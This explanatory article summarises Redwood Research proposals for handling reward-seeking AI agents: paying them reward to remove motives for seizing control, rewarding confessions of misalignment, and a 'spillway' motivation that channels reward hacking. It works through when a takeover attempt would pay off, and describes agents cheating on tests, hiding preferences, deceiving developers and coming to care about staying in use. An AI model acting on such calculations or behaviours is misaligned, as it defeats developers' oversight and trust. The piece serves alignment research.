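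Some agents might want more than a number. In Redwood Research's main example, the agent wants the developers to carry out a weight update with a reward of 1, but doesn't care whether anyone uses the updated model. The developers can therefore satisfy it by updating a copy and setting that copy aside. An agent that insisted on shaping the model in use would be much harder to satisfy.

Suppose the payment is worth 99% of the best reward the agent could get, and the agent is 95% sure that the developers will pay. If a failed attempt to seize control brings nothing, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%. If the agent instead expected honest work to bring an average of 30% of the best reward, a chance just above 30% would be enough.

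Developers could find the right payment by offering the agent a choice between a guaranteed reward and a gamble on whatever inexpensive thing it wants most. When a Redwood Research author tried this with Claude Opus 4.6, offering to donate $50 to charity, the model mostly denied having such preferences. The denial could be true, or the model could have thought that admitting to them would look bad.

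Several things could go wrong:

- The agent might stop trying hard, because it has little left to gain. A larger bonus would help, but would also bring back the reason to cheat for it.
- It might have other, more ambitious goals. If reward-seeking had been competing with a wish for power, satisfying the first could leave the second in charge.
- It might not believe the promise, especially if developers had lied to it in earlier tests.
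- It might become so capable that taking the reward by force was safer than relying on people.

This reward also controls less of the agent's behavior than the one originally promised. In the billion-dollar job, the agent would be rewarded as long as it wasn't caught doing anything dangerous, even if it made no money, so the quality of its work would depend mostly on its other motives. Redwood Research sees this as a possible advantage for work that nobody can check, since an agent that also wants to help would no longer need to impress a grader.

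Developers could also use reward to find out what an agent values. They could offer the agent reward for evidence that it is dangerously misaligned, and actually give the reward if it provides that evidence. An agent that cares only about reward, and not about staying in use, has every reason to confess, while one that wants power later has a reason to stay silent.

The difficulty lies in how developers respond to a confession. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate models seek reward and 8 of those confess. If the developers discard the 8, only 2 reward-seekers remain among 92 models, but the test couldn't detect those 2. If the developers instead keep retraining one model until it stops confessing, the model may learn to distrust the offer or to care about staying in use. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that this effect could be substantial.

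### A spillway for cheating

Satisfying a wish for reward will not help if the model cheats out of habit. In another Redwood Research essay, *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, Anders and Alex therefore propose giving the model a harmless wish for a high score before reinforcement learning begins. If training then rewards cheating, it should strengthen this wish instead of something worse, such as a wish for power. They call the wish a "spillway" motivation after the channel that carries floodwater safely around a dam.

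The model should care about scoring well on the current task, by whatever standard the developers describe. The essay compares it to a student who wants good grades but doesn't care about the number in the school's records. That student would still be proud of good work if the teacher wrote down the wrong grade, and would gain nothing by breaking into the office to change it. In training, the model might end a program early to pass the tests and get the score. In deployment, the developers tell it that it will get full marks whatever it does, so it has no reason to cheat and can do what the user wants.

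Inoculation prompting depends on an instruction influencing the model throughout training, but a model that always earns reward by cheating may learn to ignore the instruction. The spillway depends on what the model is like before training starts. Developers could use both, but the two methods might interfere with each other because the spillway gives the model an explanation for cheating other than the instruction.

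Making the wish for a high score prominent could also make the model cheat earlier and more often. The wish might displace better motives, or the model might learn to use its new skills only when it can earn a score. A model with one goal may plan better than one with many separate tricks, and so be better at deceiving its developers. Anders and Alex were still running their first experiments when they published the proposal.

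Promising full marks would also be a useful test of why a model cheats. If a model that believes the promise stops cheating, it was probably cheating for the score. If it keeps ending programs early when it has nothing to gain, the cheating is more likely a habit, and the developer will have to train it away.
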